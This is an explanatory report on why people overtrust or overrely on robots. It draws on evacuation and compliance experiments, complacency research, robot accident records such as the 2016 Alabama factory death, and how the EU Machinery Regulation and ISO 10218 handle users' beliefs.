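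*Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) cites research showing that people in emergencies seldom panic and tend to form crowds and follow them calmly. But in a simulated evacuation described in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020), people were more likely to follow a robot against the movement of a crowd if it explained its directions.

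In these results, people often underused the robot. Nearly three-quarters ignored the relay even when the robot had made no mistakes and nobody was running the other way. Wagner also cites a physical experiment by another group in which about 12% of evacuees followed a robot. Ignoring a robot that has good information could kill people, and so could staying put, which people often do. Some people were still at their desks six hours into the evacuation that followed the 1993 World Trade Center bombing.

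For this reason Wagner recommends that evacuation robots behave like authority figures, with beacon lights and forceful gestures. He also argues that using no robot is better than using one that may add to the danger. Such robots have to be ruled out first, because an authoritative manner would make people more likely to follow a bad robot as well as a good one.

People seem to follow robots more in real corridors than in virtual ones. *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023) reports a physical experiment with 112 people in which a smoke alarm went off without warning. A robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit, and 95.28% followed. (That percentage matches 101 out of 106 people, so the count probably leaves out a few.) The abstract mentions no earlier mistakes by the robot, so the result shows how readily people follow a robot guide in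 general, but not how they treat one they have reason to doubt.

It may be more awkward to walk away from a physical robot than from one on a screen. Real smoke could also make people think less about the robot's record. Wagner says that physical attempts to confirm his laboratory's simulations have had mixed results, and *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) calls the effects of the type of emergency, the robot's humanlike features and people's attitudes to automation "speculative".

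### Unopened letters and orange juice

People have to decide quickly in an evacuation. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (2015), Maha Salem and co-workers gave people more time and stranger instructions. *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots*, a companion paper by Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, describes the set-up and what participants said afterwards.

Forty people aged 19 to 60 came one at a time to the University of Hertfordshire's robot house, supposedly to have lunch with a friend. The friend was out, and the friend's robot received them. For some of them, the robot worked properly. For the others, it carried out the wrong selection when they gave it a choice and sometimes drove in the wrong direction. It then made four unusual requests or offers:

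- It asked them to throw away a pile of the friend's unopened letters.
- It asked them to pour orange juice into a plant.
- It invited them to pick up the friend's laptop and look up a recipe.
- It gave them the password to log in to the friend's account.

People rated the faulty robot significantly less trustworthy, but they were about as willing to follow its requests as people whose robot had worked properly. *Effects of Faults, Experience, and Personality on Trust in a Robot Co-Worker* (2017) reports that more than half carried out odd requests, such as the one about the juice. With only 40 people in two groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of the faults on compliance.

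The faults also had little to do with the requests. A robot that drives the wrong way may still correctly relay what its owner wants done with the post. Someone who doubted its steering but not its messages would be showing what Lee and See called specificity, which is part of good calibration. Carrying out the wrong selection is a more relevant fault, because a robot that gets a guest's choice wrong could also get its owner's instructions wrong.

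Salem and colleagues sorted people's explanations into categories that could overlap. Twenty-six of the 40 (65%) said they had just followed instructions, which the researchers called "autopilot mode". Eight (20%) mentioned the experiment or said they would not normally behave like that, and six (15%) expressed regret. One wrote that they should probably not have put the letters in the bin.

Some participants brought up Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, in which people followed an experimenter's orders to give what they believed were electric shocks. Others saw the robot as an extension of the researcher. The researchers never asked directly whether people had complied because it was an experiment, so more than eight may have done so. The letters, the plant and the account also belonged to someone else, so participants had little of their own to lose except the goodwill of an imaginary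 friend.

### A robot that contradicts a person's memory

In a more recent experiment, a robot contradicted a person's memory. Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should I Believe?*, showed 176 online participants a video of a Furhat, a talking robot head, that looked after a family's health records. The video was from the point of view of a fictional user. The robot said that it was 4 p.m. and time for the user's medication, but the user remembered that the medication was due at 5 p.m. The researchers asked participants to imagine they were the user and say what they would do.

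The video had four versions. The robot was either sociable, with greetings, gestures and references to earlier conversations, or businesslike. When the user questioned the time, the robot either repeated the information or explained it using system records, which showed that someone had changed the schedule on an iPad through the family's shared account.

Of the 176 people, 113 (64%) said they would take the medication at the robot's time and 53 (30%) at the time the user remembered. One would not take it, and nine gave another answer. Neither the explanation nor the robot's manner significantly affected the choice. Of those who heard the detailed explanation, 59% chose the robot's time, compared with 69% of those who did not.

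The explanation did change what people thought had gone wrong. Without it, half blamed the user, for example for forgetting the time, and fewer than 5% thought someone else had changed the schedule. With it, 22% blamed the user and 35% thought someone else had made a change. What people blamed was related to what they said they would do.

| Most likely cause, according to the participant | People | Chose the robot's time |
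|---|---|---|
| **The user** | 63 | 87% |
| **A change in the clocks or time zone** | 16 | 63% |
| **The robot** | 35 | 46% |
| **Someone else who changed the information** | 35 | 34% |

The 35 people who blamed the robot are the most worrying group, because 16 of them would still have followed it. Wang and colleagues call this a tendency towards overtrust and suggest that people may find it easier to accept an automated system's output. Some may instead have thought an hour made little difference, but the study didn't test this.

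It is harder to say that the 113 trusted the robot too much, because the scenario doesn't establish which time was right. Suppose the robot's schedule is right 98% of the time and the user's memory 90% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that one of the two is right. When they disagree, the robot has about an 84% chance of being right (0.98 × 0.10 against 0.90 × 0.02), so following it would be sensible. If the schedule were right only 80% of the time, that chance would fall to 31%, and trusting the user's memory would make more sense. Participants knew neither figure. They were also judging a stranger's memory, which they might doubt more easily than their own.

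In a real kitchen, a sensible person would often check the medicine's label or ring a pharmacist. The question offered only 4 p.m., 5 p.m., not taking the medicine and "other", so it probably identified few of the people who would have checked.

### Why ratings and behaviour diverge

People in the Hertfordshire house gave a faulty robot lower ratings but were no less likely to do what it asked. In a virtual maze, however, people's ratings and choices matched well. In *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Wagner and Howard (2015) let people choose before each of two rounds whether to use a robot guide. About half reported less trust after the robot had guided them badly. Saying they had trusted the robot and choosing to use it had a correlation of 0.745, where 1 would be a perfect match.

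Part of the reason may be what people were asked. In the maze, they said whether they had trusted the robot when they made that particular choice, and they could answer that trust had not been involved. A rating of a robot's general trustworthiness covers much more than one decision. Refusing was also easy in the maze, because people could turn down the robot before the round began and didn't have to walk away from it.

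Even an honest trust rating can fall without changing what someone does. A person who follows a guide whenever they think it is more likely right than wrong would keep following it if a mistake lowered their estimate from 90% to 60%. A questionnaire would show a large loss of trust, but an observer would see no change in behaviour. The decision also depends on the alternatives. In the virtual evacuation, the same sort of mistake changed behaviour much more when people could follow a crowd.

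People's ratings of a robot may also stay much the same after it makes errors. *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024) compared how older and younger adults responded when a robot that feeds people made mistakes. The older adults, who lived in an independent living facility, did not rate the robot significantly differently after errors. When they explained whether they would buy or use such a robot, 83% of their statements were about things other than its performance, such as the loss of human contact. Among younger adults, 48% of responses cited performance and errors. A question about willingness to use a robot may therefore measure how someone feels about a machine replacing a carer, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that they overlooked the errors.

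People's accounts of their own behaviour can also be wrong. Wagner says recordings of where participants went in evacuation experiments often conflict with what they say they did. Some started towards the robot's exit before turning to follow the crowd, which a count of the people at each exit would not show.

### Comparing the measures

Researchers mostly infer trust in robots from questionnaire scores, compliance, checking or bets. Each of these can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the robot's dependability.

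| Measure | What it records | What else can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| **Questionnaires** | What people say about their trust | Liking the robot, hindsight, vague questions |
| **Compliance** | Whether people do what the robot says | Politeness, authority, a lack of alternatives, disbelief in the danger |
| **Checking** | How often people inspect its work | Boredom, time pressure, the effort of checking |
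| **Bets** | Which outcome people will risk money on | Attitudes to risk, stakes too small to think about |

The most useful survey questions for detecting fake dependability are about what the robot can do. In a survey described in Wagner's slides, 55% of parents whose children had a mobility disorder expected their child to climb, jump or run with a robotic exoskeleton. Engineers can compare these expectations with what the device was built for, but a rating of 6 out of 7 for "I trust this robot" has no correct value to compare it with.

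Compliance shows what people do, which is what matters for injuries, but it is the easiest of the four measures to confuse with politeness. It also often gives only one yes-or-no result per person, so a study needs many participants to detect a moderate effect.

How often people check the robot is a better measure for routine work, because researchers can record it over days without interrupting anyone. If only time is at stake, a check is worth making when the failure rate multiplied by the time lost to a missed failure is greater than the time the check takes. Suppose the worker at the bench needs 10 seconds to inspect a part, the inspection always finds a fault, and a fault she misses takes an hour to put right. Checking every part is worthwhile if the robot gets more than one part in 360 wrong. Skipping the checks would be reasonable at one error in 1,000 parts but complacent at one in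 100, so researchers who see that she has stopped checking also need to know the robot's failure rate to judge whether she is complacent.

Bets come closest to measuring belief as a number, as long as the alternative has known odds, but even with well-chosen odds they are probably not precise enough for safety. With $2 at stake, hardly anyone will think hard about the difference between a robot that succeeds 99.9% of the time and one that succeeds 99.99% of the time, because that difference is worth less than a fifth of a cent.

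### What turns following into overtrust

To show overtrust, a researcher needs to know what the person believes the robot can do and what it can actually do. Showing overreliance also requires knowing what the person's options were and the downsides of each.

Suppose a building's guide robot leads people to a safe exit in 60 of 100 fires, and the exit signs do so in 50. A visitor who thinks the robot succeeds in 95 overtrusts it, but following it is still the better choice. If the signs worked in 80 fires, following the robot would be overreliance. In that case, a visitor who knew the robot's record but followed it out of politeness would overrely on it without overtrusting it.

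The figures also have to be for the same task and conditions as the decision, and most of these experiments have none for the robot. The guide in the staged fire, like the arm in the betting study, had no real success rate. The experiments show that many people will follow a robot soon after seeing it fail, but apart from the dark room, they mostly don't show whether following it was the wrong choice. Wagner (2024) goes further in *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, summarising his work as showing that people tend to overtrust robots and rely on them when they should not.

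## How does misplaced trust lead to injury where people and robots share work?

A worker beside a robot arm decides hundreds of times a shift how closely to watch it and where to put her hands, mostly without noticing, whereas a person who follows a robot out of a smoky corridor makes one decision. Nearly all of the worker's decisions turn out fine, because an injury happens only if something else goes wrong at the same moment.

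### From belief to injury

Suppose a worker believes that a robot arm always stops for her hand. She watches it less, because watching takes time away from her own assembly work, and she loses track of what it is doing. *Human Factors Considerations and Metrics in Shared Space Human-Robot Collaboration* (Hopko, Wang and Mehta, 2022), a review of 61 experiments, calls knowledge of this kind situation awareness and divides it into perceiving, understanding and predicting. She may perceive that the arm is still without understanding that it is waiting for a part, so she doesn't predict that it will move as soon as she puts one down.

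She also works closer to the arm, which leaves her less time to react. An arm travelling at one metre per second reaches a hand a metre away in one second and a hand 20 centimetres away in a fifth of a second. People typically need about a quarter of a second to start reacting to a signal they are waiting for, and longer if it surprises them. She can probably pull back if the arm starts a metre away, but if it starts 20 centimetres away, it hits her before she starts to move.

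None of this hurts her unless she or the robot moves unexpectedly. *A Comprehensive Narrative Review of Abrupt Movements in Human–Robot Interaction* (2026) points out that people also move abruptly, for example because of reflexes or fatigue. A worker who lunges for a falling screw can put her hand in front of a robot arm that is working perfectly.

### Evidence for complacency

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its real failure rate warrants. In the classic 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people steer, manage fuel and monitor an automated system meant to detect engine faults, all in a simulated cockpit. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people and alternated between high and low for others. People with the constant system noticed about a third of the faults it missed, while the others noticed about four-fifths.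 When people only had to monitor the engine, they noticed nearly all the faults it missed.

Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey later reviewed such experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They concluded that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, and that it affects experts as well as beginners. A worker who shares a bench with a robot faces this competition because she has her own parts to assemble.

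Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that missing a failure doesn't prove someone was complacent. Nobody can look at everything, so a person who divides their attention as well as possible will still miss some faults. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often someone monitoring well would have looked, but most experiments count only the misses.

There is less evidence from shared workspaces, but it supports the same conclusion. Hopko and colleagues report that people who trusted a collaborative robot more tended to supervise it less, and intervened in its work less often when trust and familiarity were high. In one experiment, trust above a certain level was associated with shorter looks at the task and less accurate work.

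The people in these experiments were not much like factory workers. Their average age was 27, while US machinery manufacturing workers average nearly 45. The experiments averaged about 21 participants, excluding four unusually large studies. Most measured how the robot affected people's attitudes, but few also measured how those attitudes affected the work.

One experiment suggests that errors in joint assembly don't always make people warier. In *Effects of Faults, Experience, and Personality on Trust in a Robot Co-Worker*, people built a toy racing car with Baxter, a two-armed factory robot, under time pressure. Some worked with a robot that failed to pick up a part, gave wrong instructions, or did both. Their ratings of its trustworthiness and competence were not statistically significantly lower than those given by people whose robot made no errors. The parts were light plastic, so people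 had little reason to worry about the robot's mistakes.

Being busy may raise a worker's trust in a robot as well as take up her attention. In *Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), people and a robot built pyramids together, and trust in the robot rose when the mental load was high. Rewards were also much higher in the demanding tasks, so the load may not have been the only cause. If the effect is real, a worker would trust the robot more when she has less attention left to check it.

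*Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2026) measures this attention by scoring how closely a person watches the tool or gripper at the end of the arm. The score is near 1 when the person is actively watching it move and near 0 when they are not. A low score could come from trust, boredom or concentration on a difficult screw, but in each case the worker is equally unprepared for a sudden movement.

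### What a skipped check costs

A worker can reasonably skip checks if she believes the robot rarely fails. Suppose a check takes 0.1 units of effort and always catches a failure, while a missed failure does harm equivalent to 100 units. Checking is then worthwhile if the robot fails more than once in 1,000 times. If she believes it fails once in 10,000 times, she expects only 0.01 units of harm from skipping the check, so she skips it. If it actually fails once in 200 times, the expected harm is 0.5 units, five times the effort of checking.

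She could take a while to find this out. If she skips ten checks a day, it will take about 14 working days before she is more likely than not to have seen a failure. Until she sees one, every skipped check seems to save her 0.1 units.

A wrong failure rate is only one way to reach the same decision.

| What the worker believes or faces | Failure rate she assumes | Loss she assumes | Cost of a check | Expected loss if she skips it | Decision |
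|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accurate beliefs, enough time** | 1 in 200 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.5 | Check |
| **Thinks the robot hardly ever fails** | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 | Skip |
| **Thinks a failure would be minor** | 1 in 200 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.025 | Skip |
| **Accurate beliefs, behind on her quota** | 1 in 200 | 100 | 1 | 0.5 | Skip |

Better information would help the two workers with false beliefs, but not the one who is behind on her quota. Her employer would have to make the check quicker or install a guard that makes it unnecessary.

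The worker also has to check for the right thing. At the true failure rate of 1 in 200, a check that catches only one failure in ten saves 0.05 units but takes 0.1 units to make. A worker who glances at a humanoid's face to see whether it has noticed her is probably making a check of this kind.

### Why a still robot may not be off

A robot arm can be silent and motionless for several reasons, and in most of these cases it can move again without warning. People therefore can't rely on silence to tell that it is off, as they usually can with a kettle or a drill.

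| Why the arm is still | What can start it again |
|---|---|
| **It is waiting for a part or a signal** | The part arrives, or someone clears a blocked sensor |
| **It has paused because someone is near** | The person steps out of the monitored area |
| **It has stopped on a fault** | Someone resets the fault, perhaps from a panel out of sight |
| **Someone has pressed the emergency stop** | Someone releases the button and restarts the robot |
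| **Someone has cut the power and locked the switch** | Stored energy, such as compressed air or the weight of a raised arm |

A worker can reach in with much confidence only in the last case, and only after someone has released the air and propped up the arm. Safety engineers call cutting the power and locking the switch "lockout/tagout" because the worker also attaches a tag with the name of whoever is inside.

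In accident reports, workers repeatedly assume that a still robot is off. *Errors in Human-Robot Interaction Accidents* (Guo, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) sorted the human and robot errors in 262 reports and recorded which occurred together. Misjudging whether the robot was active was among the human errors with the most links, occurring alongside nine different robot errors. The most common pairing was a worker who had not properly locked out the robot and a robot with no means of detecting the worker and stopping. The robot had often looked inactive before the worker went in.

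People can also misjudge which mode a moving robot is in. In manual mode, an industrial arm moves slowly and only while a technician holds down a switch on a handheld controller, but in automatic mode it runs its program at full speed. A worker who has seen a technician stand safely beside the arm may do the same without knowing that the mode has changed, because the mode may be shown only on the controller or by a coloured lamp. Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied similar confusion among airline pilots in the 1990s, when cockpit automation was gaining modes faster than pilots could keep track of them.

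Some humanoids may run under a remote operator's control in the morning and on their own software in the afternoon. A worker who got used to the operator's good judgement would have no obvious sign that the operator was no longer in control.

### Beliefs about stopping, weight and sight

If a robot arm stops the first time a worker puts her hand in its way, she may conclude that it always will, although one success is very little evidence. She may also be wrong about why the arm stopped. It might have reached the end of its cycle, or it might have detected her sleeve rather than her fingers.

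A collision-avoidance system that reliably stops for a person walking up to the bench could still fail to detect a finger between two metal parts. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) examined 77 severe US accidents from 2015 to 2022. The 54 involving stationary robots caused 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso. The paper recommends collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual extremities.

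Workers may also judge an arm by its weight and forget what it is holding. If an arm presses with a force of 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag, through a padded surface of ten square centimetres, the pressure is 5 newtons per square centimetre. If it presses equally hard through a screwdriver tip of five square millimetres, the pressure is 200 times as high. The arm is exactly as light as before, so a worker who learned that it was harmless when it carried foam blocks has learned nothing about screwdrivers. (Safety standards do set limits on force and pressure for this kind of contact.)

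Humanlike bodies most encourage the belief that the robot can see the worker, but robots without anything like a face can also kill people. The first robot-related death in the United States was in 1979, according to *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023). A robotic arm that retrieved parts struck a worker at a car plant and kept working, and nobody found the body for another 30 minutes.

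### Feeling safe and being safe

Workers can feel more or less safe around a robot without any change in how likely it is to injure them. Rubagotti, Tusseyeva and colleagues (2021), in *Perceived Safety in Physical Human Robot Interaction*, reviewed 114 papers on this feeling, which researchers study under many names, including comfort, trust, stress and fear. Rubagotti and colleagues consider perceived safety worth improving because constant stress can damage a worker's health even if the robot never touches her.

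Familiarity mostly makes people feel safer. Hopko and colleagues report that people with experience of collaborative robots accept and trust them more, although a well-publicised accident can counteract this. In a 2009 experiment, Leila Takayama and Caroline Pantofaru found that people with experience of robots also kept less personal space around one than people without it.

There is much less evidence about how familiarity affects physical safety, and familiarity could make injury more or less likely. A practised worker knows the arm's usual path and can keep out of it, but she may also stand closer and check less, and the arm would hit her as hard as it would a new worker.

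*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) cites research on developing countries in which injury rates rose in the first years after industries adopted robots and fell later as safety regulation took effect. Injuries fell there because of what employers and regulators did, not because workers felt more at ease.

New workers get hurt as well. Of the Ohio claims, 98 came from temporary-agency workers in manufacturing. Suresh and colleagues note that such workers often don't know the workplace and lack safety training. Familiarity may reduce one kind of accident while increasing another, but we can't tell whether temporary or permanent staff were at greater risk without knowing how many hours each group spent near robots.

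### What the accident figures include

Official accident records are the best evidence of how people get hurt, although they lag well behind the technology. The Ohio study, published in March 2026, covers claims only through 2020. Layne's count of US deaths ends in 2017, and NIOSH, the US government's occupational safety research institute, still cites it in its overview *Robotics in the Workplace*.

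| Record | Period | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US deaths** (Layne) | 1992–2017 | 41 | In 32, a robot moving under its own power hit the worker; 24 mention maintenance |
| **Severe US accidents** (*Robot-related injuries in the workplace*) | 2015–2022 | 77 | 54 involved stationary robots and 23 mobile ones |
| **Ohio compensation claims** (Suresh and colleagues) | 2001–2020 | 1,076 | 58% contact with objects or equipment, 21% overexertion, 11% falls, slips and trips |
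| **Injuries in South Korea** (Lee and colleagues) | 2009–2019 | 369 | 52% trapped or crushed, 36% collisions |

The Korean figures come from *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021). The rows count different things and some overlap, so adding them up would be meaningless.

Many of the injuries have little to do with anyone's beliefs about a robot. In the Ohio claims, 31% of injuries came from falls, slips and trips or from overexertion, such as straining a back while lifting robot parts or loading a machine. About 85% of the claims involved no more than a week off work, while six cases of permanent total disability accounted for about half of the total cost.

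The number of claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have helped. That is plausible, but they couldn't calculate injury rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers for all employers, and the pandemic may have reduced claims in 2020. They classed 76% of the claims as involving collaboration with a robot, but that label probably covers many ordinary industrial arms. Robots designed for shared work were barely on sale for the first half of the period, and the researchers had only one to three sentences about each accident.

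People most often die or get hurt when work departs from the normal routine. Of the 17 US deaths for which Layne could identify the type of maintenance, 12 happened while someone was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. In Korea, 43% of the injuries happened during maintenance. Another 46% happened during operation, but Lee and colleagues say these involved abnormal jobs, such as removing debris without stopping the robot properly. In *Identifying human-robot interaction (HRI) incident archetypes* (2025), a network analysis of 303 accident reports, a pattern called "unexpected activation" accounted for over 60% of accidents.

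Misplaced trust may be most dangerous during a jam. The robot has stopped and the worker wants it running again, but she can't tell from hundreds of uneventful handovers what it does when a jam clears.

### What the records can't settle

We can't assume that all these deaths and injuries came from misplaced trust. Lee and colleagues name unsafe behaviour as the direct cause of 237 of the 369 Korean accidents (64%), but one of the behaviours they list, "access to dangerous places", doesn't show what the worker believed about the robot. She might have thought it was off, or known that it was on and been in a hurry.

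Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the reports they used lack the detail needed to explain why workers made errors, and leave out failures by supervisors and managers. Their category of misjudging the robot's status is closest to fake dependability, but hindsight may make this error seem more common than it was, because almost anyone hit by a robot that restarted can look as if they had misjudged it. Their analysis is also not independent of the Korean one, since 200 of their 262 reports came from it.

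In 1984, an operator died after entering the working area of a die-casting robot without shutting it down. According to *Robotics*, a page by OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, the operator had gone in to do maintenance, and the back of the robot pinned them against a steel safety pole. The US public health agency, CDC (1985), reported that the barrier was probably better at stopping people from wandering in than from going in on purpose. Neither the operator nor the other workers seem to have realised that the robot's back could trap someone against the pole.

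That last finding describes a faulty mental model, which is understandable because people watch the working end of the arm while the back of the machine swings the other way. But the same accident involved poor guarding and a failure to cut the power, and a better fence could have saved the operator without changing what anyone believed about the robot.

Production pressure is clearer in a death at an Alabama car-parts factory in June 2016. The line had stopped, and Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old temporary worker, went into a robot's station with three colleagues to clear a sensor fault. The robot restarted and crushed her. OSHA found that the employer had let workers enter without shutting down and securing the machinery, and had not provided safety locks. Peter Waldman reported in *Bloomberg Businessweek* in 2017 that the team had called maintenance but nobody came. The team's quota was 420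 dashboard frames a shift, and a colleague said they seldom made more than 350.

Elsea may have believed that a robot with a fault would stay still, or she may have known that it could move and thought she had no choice. In either case, a lock on the power switch would have saved her life.

In another case that Layne summarises, a worker was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it reactivated and crushed the worker. Of these cases, this one looks most like a false belief that a still machine is off, but the summary covers only the worker's actions and the lack of a proper shutdown. Investigators can find a missing lock long after a fatal accident, when it is too late to ask what the victim expected the robot to do. The records are therefore fairly strong evidence about lockout and guarding, but weaker evidence about trust.

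According to NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types*, a standard way of classifying robot-related injuries would make cases easier to identify and monitor. Investigators could also ask surviving workers what they thought the robot was doing just before it moved.

### Humanoids and legged robots

These records contain almost nothing about humanoids, which began regular factory and warehouse work only in the last few years. In November 2025, Figure reported that its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina. By 2026, several companies were running pilots in factories.

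At many industrial sites, barriers still keep people away from robots. Victoria Turk reported in *MIT Technology Review* in June 2025 that Digit, a two-legged warehouse robot made by Agility Robotics, worked behind panels or laser barriers because it sometimes falls. At a trade show that March, it moved boxes capably until it collapsed onto the concrete floor.

An emergency stop makes a fixed robot arm brake and hold its position, but it can create a new danger with a two-legged robot. The robot stays upright only because its motors correct its balance many times a second, so it falls if someone cuts the power.

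If a robot fell like a rigid, uniform pole 1.8 metres tall, and was leaning five degrees when the power went off, it would reach the floor in about 1.3 seconds, and its top would land at about seven metres per second. A real robot's knees and hips would buckle, so it might fall in a different direction or land in a heap, making it harder for a bystander to know where to step. At 65 kilograms, about the weight Turk gives for such a machine, it could seriously injure someone it fell on.

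Engineers can program the robot to crouch or sit before it switches off. This helps if the fault is minor, but it requires working motors, sensors and software, and somebody may have pressed the stop button because one of these failed. It also takes time, and the robot is still moving until it finishes. A worker who has learned on other machines that the red button makes everything safe may press it and step forward to help a colleague just as the robot comes down.

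Balance software can also make a robot dangerous when the robot cannot fall. In July 2025, a video showed a Unitree H1 humanoid thrashing while it hung from a stand. Cix Liv, whose company REK was working with the robot, explained that the team had run a whole-body control program while the robot's feet were off the ground. An onlooker might reasonably have thought that a tethered robot was the safest kind to stand beside.

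Four-legged robots are usually lower and lighter and can often lie down when they stop, so a fall on a flat floor is less serious. On stairs, however, they can fall onto anyone below. People used to a robot dog following them around a yard may not think to wait until it reaches the top before they start climbing.

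## What do safety standards and laws assume about users' beliefs?

Machine safety standards and laws mostly assume that people will sometimes be careless, hurried or wrong about a machine, and that the machine should not injure them when they are. These rules rely on the user's understanding only for risks that designers can't remove or guard against.

Companies can usually choose whether to follow technical standards, while laws are binding. In the European Union, a manufacturer that follows an officially recognised standard can presume that its machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

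### Design first, warnings last

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, gives manufacturers three ways to protect people and requires them to use these in order:

1. **Remove the hazard by design, or make it as small as possible.** At the bench, engineers could give the arm rounded edges and a motor too weak to break a finger.
2. **Guard against the risk that remains.** They could add a fence, or a sensor that stops the arm when a hand comes near.
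3. **Tell users about any risk that is still left.** The manufacturer also has to say whether they need training or protective equipment.

The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), and replaces a 2006 directive with the same order of protection. (Some guides still give 14 January, which the EU has since corrected, as IBF Solutions shows.)

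Information comes last because it protects people only if they notice it, understand it, remember it and have time to act on it. Suppose a sign tells the worker to wait until the arm is still, and she does so 99% of the time. If she reaches in 20 times a shift, she will forget about once every five shifts. A rounded gripper still gives her some protection when she forgets.

Misunderstanding how the robot works can be worse than forgetting to wait. If the worker believes the robot sees her hand whenever its head faces her, she may skip the wait every time it does. Her colleagues see the same head and may make the same mistake, so they are less likely to correct her.

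How well guards work also depends partly on what people believe. Someone who is sure that an arm always stops for people may see no harm in switching off a scanner that keeps halting production, which is one reason the regulation requires guards that are hard to bypass. Some safeguards are also invisible. Ferraro, Di Donato and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptivity in human-robot-interaction*, point out that a risk assessment defines the space people share with the robot, but people can't physically perceive its limits. If an arm slows down whenever a worker crosses an unmarked boundary, she may conclude that the arm is always slow.

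Two of the regulation's less prominent requirements could help with fake dependability. Designers must avoid creating work that requires long periods of concentrated monitoring, which people are bad at. Designers must also let users test the safety functions where applicable, so a worker could use a dummy hand to check whether the arm stops.

### From collaborative robots to collaborative applications

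ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. The International Organization for Standardization published a revised version in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself, which ISO (2025) treats as an "incomplete machine". Part 2 covers the finished application, including the tool, the workpiece and the surrounding equipment. Neither part applies where the public has access.

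ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* lists the main changes to Part 1, including clearer requirements for functional safety (whether safety functions, such as stopping the robot, work when needed) and new requirements for operating modes and cybersecurity. The revision also sorts robots into two classes and specifies how to measure the maximum force of those in Class I. Part 2 is now three times as long, according to IDEC, a maker of industrial controls, and has a new clause on assessing contact between people and an application's moving parts.

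Both parts now include material from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for people and robots working together, although ISO still describes it as a complement to Part 2. It is best known for limiting how hard a robot may press on each area of the body. Ferraro and colleagues trace the pressure limits to a study of pain at the University of Mainz. Each limit is the 75th percentile of the values recorded for that area, so three-quarters of the values were at or below it. Contact within the limit can therefore still hurt many people.

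Ferraro and colleagues describe four methods for people and robots to share a space, including limiting force, and each method requires the worker to expect something different.

| Method | What the robot does | What the worker could get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitored stop** | Stops while a person is in the shared space | It may start again when she steps out |
| **Hand guiding** | Moves as the person guides it by hand | It may move by itself once she has finished guiding it |
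| **Speed and separation monitoring** | Keeps a safe distance, which can depend on its speed | It may still come close if it moves slowly |
| **Power and force limiting** | May touch her, but with limited force | It doesn't necessarily stop before contact |

One robot can use several of these methods during the same task. Ferraro and colleagues argue that workers need to know immediately which one is in use. A worker who learned during the monitored stop that the arm keeps still when she is near would wrongly expect the same after the robot switched to a method that lets it move near her.

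Manufacturers have long sold force-limited arms as "collaborative robots" or "cobots", which suggests that the arm itself is safe to work beside. Packaging News' *What's in a name* reports that Part 2 no longer uses the term. Only an application can count as collaborative, because the danger also depends on what the robot holds and does. *ANSI and A3 Publish Revised R15.06 Industrial Robot Safety Standard* (Van der Hoeven, 2025) describes the same change in the American version.

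Suppose a force-limited arm holding a steel panel presses the panel's unfinished edge against the back of a worker's hand with 50 newtons of force. ISO/TS 15066 allows 140 newtons for a hand trapped in this way. But if the edge touches her along a line two centimetres long and 0.2 millimetres wide, the pressure is 1,250 newtons per square centimetre, about six times the limit for the back of the hand. The edge could also cut her, and a limit based on pain from blunt pressure isn't designed to prevent cuts.

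Someone who bought the arm as a "collaborative robot" could easily believe that it was safe as sold. In that case, the label creates fake dependability even if the arm has no face or voice. The new wording should help the engineers who assess applications, because it directs their attention to the panel as well as the arm. It will probably help workers less, since they seldom read standards and may keep hearing "cobot" from the people around them.

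### Is overtrust foreseeable misuse?

The European Union requires manufacturers to consider both the intended use of a machine and its "reasonably foreseeable misuse". This misuse is use that the instructions don't intend but that "may result from readily predictable human behaviour".

Overtrust is an attitude, so it can't be misuse under this definition, but the overreliance it leads to can be. If the instructions are to wait until the arm is still, and a worker reaches past it while it is moving because she thinks it has detected her, she is using the robot in a way the manufacturer didn't intend. Whether the manufacturer should have foreseen this depends on how predictable her behaviour was.

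Ferraro and colleagues give two examples of foreseeable misuse from ISO 12100, the general standard for assessing the risks of machines. The first is behaviour that results from carelessness or a lack of concentration, which covers complacency fairly well. The second is behaviour that results from pressure to keep the machine running, which covers a worker who is behind on her quota. Neither example quite describes someone who is paying attention and believes the robot will stop.

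The case for calling a user's behaviour predictable is strongest when she approaches a stopped robot, because accident reports repeatedly describe workers who did so before the robot moved. The case is weaker when she assumes that a humanoid notices whatever its head is facing, because a manufacturer could argue that nobody has shown how often people act on that assumption.

If a kind of misuse is foreseeable and risky, the manufacturer has to design the machine to prevent it and can't just forbid it in the manual. The regulation separately requires that reasonably foreseeable human errors during operation do not lead to hazardous situations, which could cover some of the same behaviour.

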